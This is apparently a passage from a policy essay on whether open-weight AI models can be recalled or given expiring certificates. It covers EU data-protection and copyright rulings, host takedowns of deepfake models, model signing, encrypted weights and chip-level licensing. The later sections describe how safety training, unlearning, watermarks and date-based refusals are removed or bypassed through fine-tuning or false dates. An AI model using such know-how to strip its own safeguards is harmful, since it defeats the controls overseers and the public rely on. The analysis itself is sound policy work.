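R1's weights stayed online throughout. The authorities objected to the flow of personal data to DeepSeek, and users who switched from the app to a copy on their own computer solved that problem, because a local copy sends DeepSeek nothing. Other companies could also offer the model. Microsoft added it to its Azure cloud service on 29 January, the day before the Italian order.

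Such measures would only partly deal with a lapsed certificate. A regulator could close the developer's own app within days, as Italy did, even if the developer denied that the law applied. But if the fault were in the model itself, such as a tendency to give dangerous medical advice, every local copy would still have it.

### Opinion 28/2024: when a user must check the training

Data protection law may apply to the weights themselves if the developer unlawfully used personal data to train them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, considered this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request.

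Much depends on whether the finished model still contains personal data. Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, including names and addresses. The Board considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, using all the means they are reasonably likely to use.

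If a model is anonymous, the developer's unlawful training should not make later use of the model unlawful, though users must still lawfully handle any personal data they enter into it. If the model contains personal data and another organisation deploys it, that organisation must appropriately assess whether the developer trained it lawfully. It should check, for example, where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach. The Board expects more thorough checks where the risks to people are greater.

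A deployer can therefore be responsible for failing to check, but is not automatically responsible for the developer's breach. The check is difficult for open-weight models because few of their developers disclose much about their training data. A hospital can look up public rulings in an afternoon, but it cannot trace data that the developer never disclosed.

The Board also considered the declaration of conformity, in which the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state that the system complies with data protection law. Authorities may take the declaration into account, but it does not prove compliance. By the same reasoning, a deployer could not rely on a valid certificate alone, and an expired one would not prove that the training was unlawful.

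An authority that finds that a model was trained unlawfully can, in serious cases, order the developer to delete it. The order would not bind a hospital with its own copy. But once the finding was public, any European organisation that deployed the model and did its checks would discover the finding and have to justify continuing to use the model. This is probably the closest European law comes to a recall that works through users, and it does not need the developer's cooperation.

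Later judgments have not settled what a model contains. In a September 2025 ruling about the Single Resolution Board, a banking authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes may be personal data for one recipient but not for another, depending on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. The ruling does little to help a deployer whose model gives a real person's name and address when asked.

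Two copyright rulings from November 2025 disagreed on whether a model's weights can contain copies of the works it was trained on. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights do not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they had memorised. If higher courts adopt the Munich view, anyone who copies a file of weights may also be copying the works inside it. Rights holders would then have grounds to act against hosts and businesses, whether or not the model had ever held a certificate.

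### What hosts remove, and what comes back

Hosting sites remove models that break the sites' own rules, often only after outside pressure. Civitai, a site that specialises in image generators, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors. By July, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

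Replacing a deleted model of this kind takes little work. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. Many were LoRAs, which can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes to make. After a host deletes one, its maker still has the pictures, the base model and probably a backup.

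Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual images made without consent, but the company has enforced it inconsistently. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that when a journalist sent the company links to models for making deepfake pornography, it removed only some of them.

Hugging Face also runs Spaces, web pages where visitors can use a model without downloading it. The European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine popular image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven undressed her in response to a plain request. Its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking the images they produced. AI Forensics also monitored visitors' requests and found that 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the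 targets in 95%, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

In their full report, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) caution that an AI model did part of the classification, that they did not examine private Spaces, and that they draw no legal conclusions. But Hugging Face itself runs the tools they studied, so it has far more control over them than over a downloaded file. It could check the images before visitors see them, or switch off a Space.

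Two days after *WIRED* reported the audit, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter questioning Hugging Face about the tools and citing the company's own content policy. Such attention can get particular models removed, but only if somebody outside the company finds them first.

Casper and colleagues note that hosts struggle to identify models that violate their policies because there are so many models, with such varied technical designs, and more arrive every day. Names and descriptions help only if uploaders are honest. Running each model would reveal more but takes computing time, and testing what each could do after further training takes even more.

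### Recognising a derivative

A host required to remove a model whose certificate has lapsed, and everything made from that model, must first recognise them. Checksums can identify exact copies but not derivatives.

The ancestry that uploaders declare covers some of the rest, but an uploader who wants to avoid a ban can leave it out or name a different model.

A developer can prepare for this by watermarking the model before publishing it. One method trains the model to respond unusually to a secret prompt, so that an investigator who knows the prompt can test a suspected copy even through a website. Another adds a faint pattern of noise to the weights, which an investigator can check only with access to the file. A third marks the output as the model generates it, but this usually relies on separate software that users can switch off.

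Casper and colleagues report that marks on a model's output can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or compression, the same changes that produce derivatives. Some marks in the weights are harder to remove, but they can fail if someone combines several kinds of change or trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. Few developers seem to have tried marking their models. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of the most-downloaded open model families of 2025 and several well-known image and video generators, and found no mention of watermarks or any other method of tracing the model.

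Investigators can also compare two models' weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model resembles its parent far more than two separately trained models resemble each other. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this resemblance that require no preparation by the developer, and have reconstructed family trees of models from weights alone. Comparing one pair takes little computation. Merged models, which have several parents, are harder to trace, as are models that were trained on another model's answers and share none of its weights. Someone who deliberately disguises a model's origin may also defeat the tests.

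Even an accurate test produces many false alarms on a site the size of Hugging Face. Suppose a host searches 1.88 million models for the 146 known derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1, using a test with invented error rates: it recognises 99% of true derivatives and wrongly flags one unrelated model in a thousand. It would find about 145 derivatives and flag nearly 1,900 unrelated models, so only about one flag in 14 would be right. The host could immediately exclude many models whose structure differs from Granite's, but if it automatically deleted everything the test flagged, it would mostly delete other people's work. The test is better suited to checking a model somebody has already reported, or one that a bank presents to its inspector.

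### Giving a lapse legal effect for users

Businesses and public bodies are the most promising targets for such laws. Legislators could require deployers to check that a system's certificate is still valid. A health authority, for example, could forbid hospitals to run a system more than six months after its certificate lapses, unless they have tested it themselves. Inspectors could ask for a list of the models in use, compare checksums and require suppliers to declare which model each derivative came from. A false declaration would itself be a breach, which is easier to prove than which model a derivative came from.

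Large hosts could remove some copies of lapsed models if a public register listed the models and their checksums. The law would also have to make supplying lapsed models illegal, because the notice procedure in the Digital Services Act covers illegal content, and an expired certificate does not by itself make a file illegal. Blocking a model would be excessive if its certificate lapsed only because of an unpaid renewal fee. A register that gave the reason for each lapse would let hosts remove the dangerous models and put a warning on the others.

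These measures lose most of their effect outside that group. A hospital in Nairobi would have no duty to consult a European register, and a small site abroad could ignore a request to remove a file. Inspectors do not check people's home computers, and police would normally need grounds to suspect a crime before searching one.

A government could give them those grounds by making it an offence to possess any lapsed model. The British offence avoids most of the injustice this would cause because it covers files made or adapted for a purpose that is almost never lawful. A lapsed model is the same file its owner could lawfully use the day before it lapsed, and the owner may have downloaded it years ago without knowing it had a certificate. Scientists keep old models to repeat earlier experiments, and security researchers keep them to study their faults, which are often most interesting after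 a model has failed a reassessment.

Lawmakers could require proof that the owner knew the certificate had expired, and exempt researchers, archives and businesses that need time to switch. These exemptions would be reasonable, but they would cover most of the people likely to obey. The offence would then apply mainly to private users the police have no practical way of finding, and to criminals who could already be prosecuted for what they do with the model.

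## Attempts to build an expiry date into the model

An end date built into the model would apply to every copy, including those inspectors cannot find. Engineers have built several possible parts of such a mechanism, but mostly for other purposes, such as detecting tampered files or stopping customers from sharing a product they bought.

### Signed models

A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. The signer has two linked keys, one secret and one public. A program computes a checksum of the file and uses the secret key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file, and the check fails if even one number in the weights has changed.

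Users also need to know whose key it is. A signing certificate is a statement by a trusted organisation, the certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular person or company. Like a conformity certificate, it has an end date, but it confirms the signer's identity, not the model's safety. If somebody steals the secret key, the authority can revoke the signing certificate early by announcing that nobody should trust it. This protects only users whose software checks for revocations.

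The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard for signing AI models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists all of a model's files with a checksum for each, then signs the list. The signature is a separate file, so the model does not change. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

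The standard works with Sigstore, a free signing service whose certificates are valid for only 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page. The signer logs in to an existing account to prove their identity, receives a certificate and signs the model, and a public log records the time. Years later, a user can check the log to confirm that the model was signed within those 10 minutes, so the signature is still good even though the certificate has expired. Sigstore's *Security Model* says that certificates that last for years require developers to guard a secret key all that time and re-sign everything before the end date, which short-lived certificates avoid. It adds that revocation "doesn't scale well".

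A conformity certificate for published weights could work in the same way. It would state that on 2 December 2027 a named assessor tested a file, identified by its checksum, using specified methods, and found that it met the requirements. That statement would still be true in 2040, so it would not need an end date. The technical means largely exist. The Coalition for Secure AI wants signers to be able to attest to a model's properties, such as a test score, and other organisations to be able to add their own statements. A fine-tuned version would no longer match the signature, so nobody could pass it off as the file the assessor examined.

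A hospital also wants to know whether the model is still safe to use, and it cannot learn that from a signed statement about 2027. The certifier would have to publish the model's current status, and the hospital's software would have to check it. Notary Project, which provides a way to sign packaged software, has an optional field that could help. Its *Signature specification* describes the field as a "best by use" time, which the signer chooses.

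The effect of an expiry date depends on the user's settings. Tenable's *CVE-2024-23332*, an entry in a catalogue of security weaknesses, describes how an attacker who controls a download site could supply outdated packages with expired Notary Project signatures. Software with a "strict" policy would reject these packages, but software with a "permissive" policy might use them.

Checking an AI model's signature is often a separate step that users can forget. Google (2023) was already working to have signature checks built into the software that saves and loads models. Two years later, the OpenSSF tool still gave users a separate command for checking a signature, although developers could also build the check into their own software. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking just before the model loads, and suggests that hosting sites could reject files with invalid signatures. The check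 takes little longer than computing the checksums. But anyone can skip it or delete the signature file, and the model will run exactly as before.

### Encrypted weights and renewable licences

Encryption gives the developer something to withhold. The developer publishes the weights in scrambled form, and users need a key to run them.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a file format that encrypts each block of weights with its own key and locks those keys with a master key. The file also contains rules about who may load the model and on what kind of machine. When a user opens the file, the loading software can send details of the machine to a key server, which returns the master key if the rules allow it. If the server stopped returning the key on the day a certificate lapsed, nobody new could start using the model.

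Encrypted models take longer to load. In tests with the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, loading with PyTorch took 95 seconds instead of 1.6, and peak memory use tripled. With NumPy, the time rose from 41 seconds to 95. Users face this delay each time they load the model, not each time they ask it a question. Most of the time went to copying and converting data rather than decrypting it, so better engineering could probably reduce the delay.

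A more serious problem is that the decrypted weights are then held in the computer's ordinary memory, where its owner can copy them. Zhu and colleagues designed the format to stop an attacker, such as a thief, who has the file but has never had the keys. An expiry date has to stop someone who was previously allowed to use the model and so has already had the keys.

Three other methods have the same limitation. They can keep out people without a key, but a key that a user already holds will keep working after the certificate lapses unless something outside the file takes it away. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) reduces a model's accuracy to near-random guessing without the right key, or about 10% on a task with ten possible answers. *LoREnc* (2026) secures part of a model's weights so that only authorised users can restore its normal behaviour. It aims for practical resistance to attack without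 a formal cryptographic guarantee. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) ties the scrambling of the model to each user's own key and needs no special hardware.

Protected hardware could hide a model's weights from the person running it. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer designed so that even the owner cannot read what is inside. In *Amulet* (2025), a user downloads an encrypted model, the hardware proves to the developer that it has not been tampered with, and the key then goes straight into the protected area. Because this area is too slow to run a large model, it disguises the weights and passes them to the ordinary graphics chip, which does most of the arithmetic. The protected area then removes the disguise from the result.

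*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a licence that works on only one device. The developer's server encrypts the key so that only that device's secure hardware can unlock it, so a copy of the file is useless on any other machine. The proposal is meant to prevent copying, but a developer could also require the device to renew its licence every month. The device would then need regular contact with the server, or a clock that its owner could not set back. A hospital using the model would have to buy suitable machines, and it would lose the model if the developer went bankrupt and the server shut down.

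A single leak would also end the arrangement for everyone, because once one user posts the decrypted weights online, the model becomes an ordinary open-weight model with no expiry date. Suppose that each licensed user has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak over a four-year certificate is then about 4% with ten users and 98% with a thousand. The 0.1% rate is invented, but the example shows why a scheme that works for a few selected partners may fail for a model with a mass audience.

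Homomorphic encryption would avoid this danger because it lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Casper and colleagues describe a design in which the developer publishes an encrypted model, but only the developer can encrypt users' questions for it. If the developer stopped doing so, every copy would become useless. This is the closest any of these proposals comes to a true expiry date, but it is far too slow. Zhu and colleagues report that a fully encrypted model with about 100 million parameters, making it about 7,500 times smaller than GLM-5.3, needs several minutes for each pass through the network. A language model typically makes one pass for each token it writes, so at three minutes a pass, an answer of 300 tokens would take 15 hours.

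A developer can also publish most of the model and keep a few layers on its own server. Users' copies then stop working when the server does. The two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part of a small model, and that nobody knows how much harder this is for a large one.

Tse and colleagues call encrypted weights and key management inside graphics chips conceptually promising, but report that nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model.

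### Licence checks in the chips

A licence check in the chip could take two forms. In the first, which Casper and colleagues call hardware locking, the developer locks a particular model to approved chips. The hardware certifies that the model may run on it, creating a chain of trust from the chip to the weights. This strengthens the encrypted licences described above, but the developer has to choose it before release, and it does nothing about a model that is already public in readable form.

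A chip could instead be designed to refuse to run any model without a valid licence, whether or not the model's developer wanted one. This is the only proposal in this section that could, in principle, retire weights already in circulation. However, all models run as the same kind of arithmetic on different numbers. A list of banned checksums would miss any copy with even one changed weight, so the chip would have to reject every model that was not on a list of permitted ones. Every student's fine-tuned model would need approval before it could run. The chip would also have to distinguish AI models from weather forecasts and video games, which use much of the same arithmetic.

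Chips that people already own have no such check, so models small enough for a gaming computer would keep running until the last of today's machines broke. After the Fable 5 shutdown, foreign governments would also hesitate to buy chips that another government could disable.

Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear whether hardware locking could help even as a temporary stage before full release. They expect it to be useful for safety only in niche applications, partly because smaller developers may be unable to afford the specialised hardware.

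### Training a model to resist change

Some researchers try to build the protection into the weights themselves, so that it needs no server or special chip. They train a model so that attempts to add a harmful ability fail or remove much of the model's general ability. Tse and colleagues cite a 2023 paper, *Self-Destructing Models*, whose subtitle gives its aim as "increasing the costs of harmful dual uses", which is more modest than the timer its title might suggest.

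The protection has been weak so far. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights slightly after processing some examples. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo the leading methods of safety training and "unlearning" within dozens of steps. Inventors of new defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples or more, but even the best hold for only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some unlearning methods.

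Several hundred fine-tuning steps take little time, and Casper and colleagues note that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Defences that survive repeated fine-tuning also tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes it less useful to ordinary users. A defence that blocked all fine-tuning would also prevent people from adapting the model to a minority language.

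Even a model that perfectly resisted modification would not expire, because people could keep using the original file unchanged. It would work as well in 2040 as on the day of release. A developer could train the model to refuse all requests after a certain date, but the model has no clock and can get the date only from its input. A user could supply an earlier date, or remove the refusal by fine-tuning, as people already do with other refusals.

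Resistance to change could also help certification by keeping the assessor's findings accurate for longer, if it stopped anyone from producing a working derivative with dangerous new abilities. Developers cannot count on this yet. When Thinking Machines released its open-weight Inkling models in 2026, it also tested versions it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* justifies these tests on the grounds that a refusal is not a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

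### Openness against revocability

Better engineering cannot remove the conflict between openness and expiry. People value open weights because they can read, change and run them without asking anyone. A user who can do all this can also remove the date check. If the user can't remove it, part of the model must be hidden from them or depend on a machine that someone else controls. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that split models, hardware locking and homomorphic encryption do not produce open-weight releases in the traditional sense, because users cannot run the full model independently.

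A developer who calls a model both open-weight and revocable is therefore probably using one of the words loosely. If the file is free to download but useless without a key, the hospital in Nairobi depends on the key server much as it would depend on a closed model's developer. If instead the hospital can run the model offline for as long as it likes, the developer can only ask it to stop.

The conflict is less severe for models that would otherwise stay closed. An encrypted model on a clinic's own machine offers less freedom than open weights, but it lets the clinic keep patient records on site instead of sending them to the developer. The developer can still end the licence if somebody finds a dangerous fault. A clinic that accepts this arrangement should ask for a notice period, and for an independent organisation to hold a spare key in case the developer goes out of business.

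Researchers and security teams often need to change a model that is too risky to publish. Hosted fine-tuning lets them make some of these changes by training the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service called Tinker, argues that this captures most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use and revoke access. That is probably true for a researcher with a six-month project, but not for a government that wants a model nobody can switch off or a scientist who needs to repeat an experiment in ten years.

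CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* suggests that in future some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. If these users received readable files, the developer could enforce an end date only by contract. Contracts could work with ten laboratories that have reputations to lose, but a few thousand licensees would be much harder to supervise.

A developer might also divide a model into a permanent part and a revocable one. Tse and colleagues describe work from July 2026 in which researchers trained selected abilities into separate modules that a developer can leave out of the published weights. The researchers have so far shown this only at small scale. If it worked for a large model, a company could publish a general model without its most dangerous hacking skills and offer the module containing them to vetted defenders through its own servers. A certificate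 for that module could have an end date that worked. The certificate for the published part would describe the assessment at release, as a signature does. The assessor would have to consider whether attackers could train the missing skills back in.

Organisations that run fully open models and want to follow the rules need only a much simpler scheme. A certifier could publish a signed status for each model, valid for 30 days, and replace it every month while the model remained in good standing. A hospital's software would check the status before loading the model. If the certifier withdrew its approval, the check would fail within 30 days, even if the software could not reach the certifier. The hospital could turn the check off, but its inspectors could require it to stay on.

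The hospital would still have to decide what its software should do when a model's status expires. If the software blocked every model with an expired status, and the certifier went bankrupt and stopped signing, every model on the certifier's list would shut down within a month, although nothing was wrong with them. For a model that sorts emergency calls, a safer setting would show a warning when the status is out of date and block the model only after a signed notice of a serious fault.
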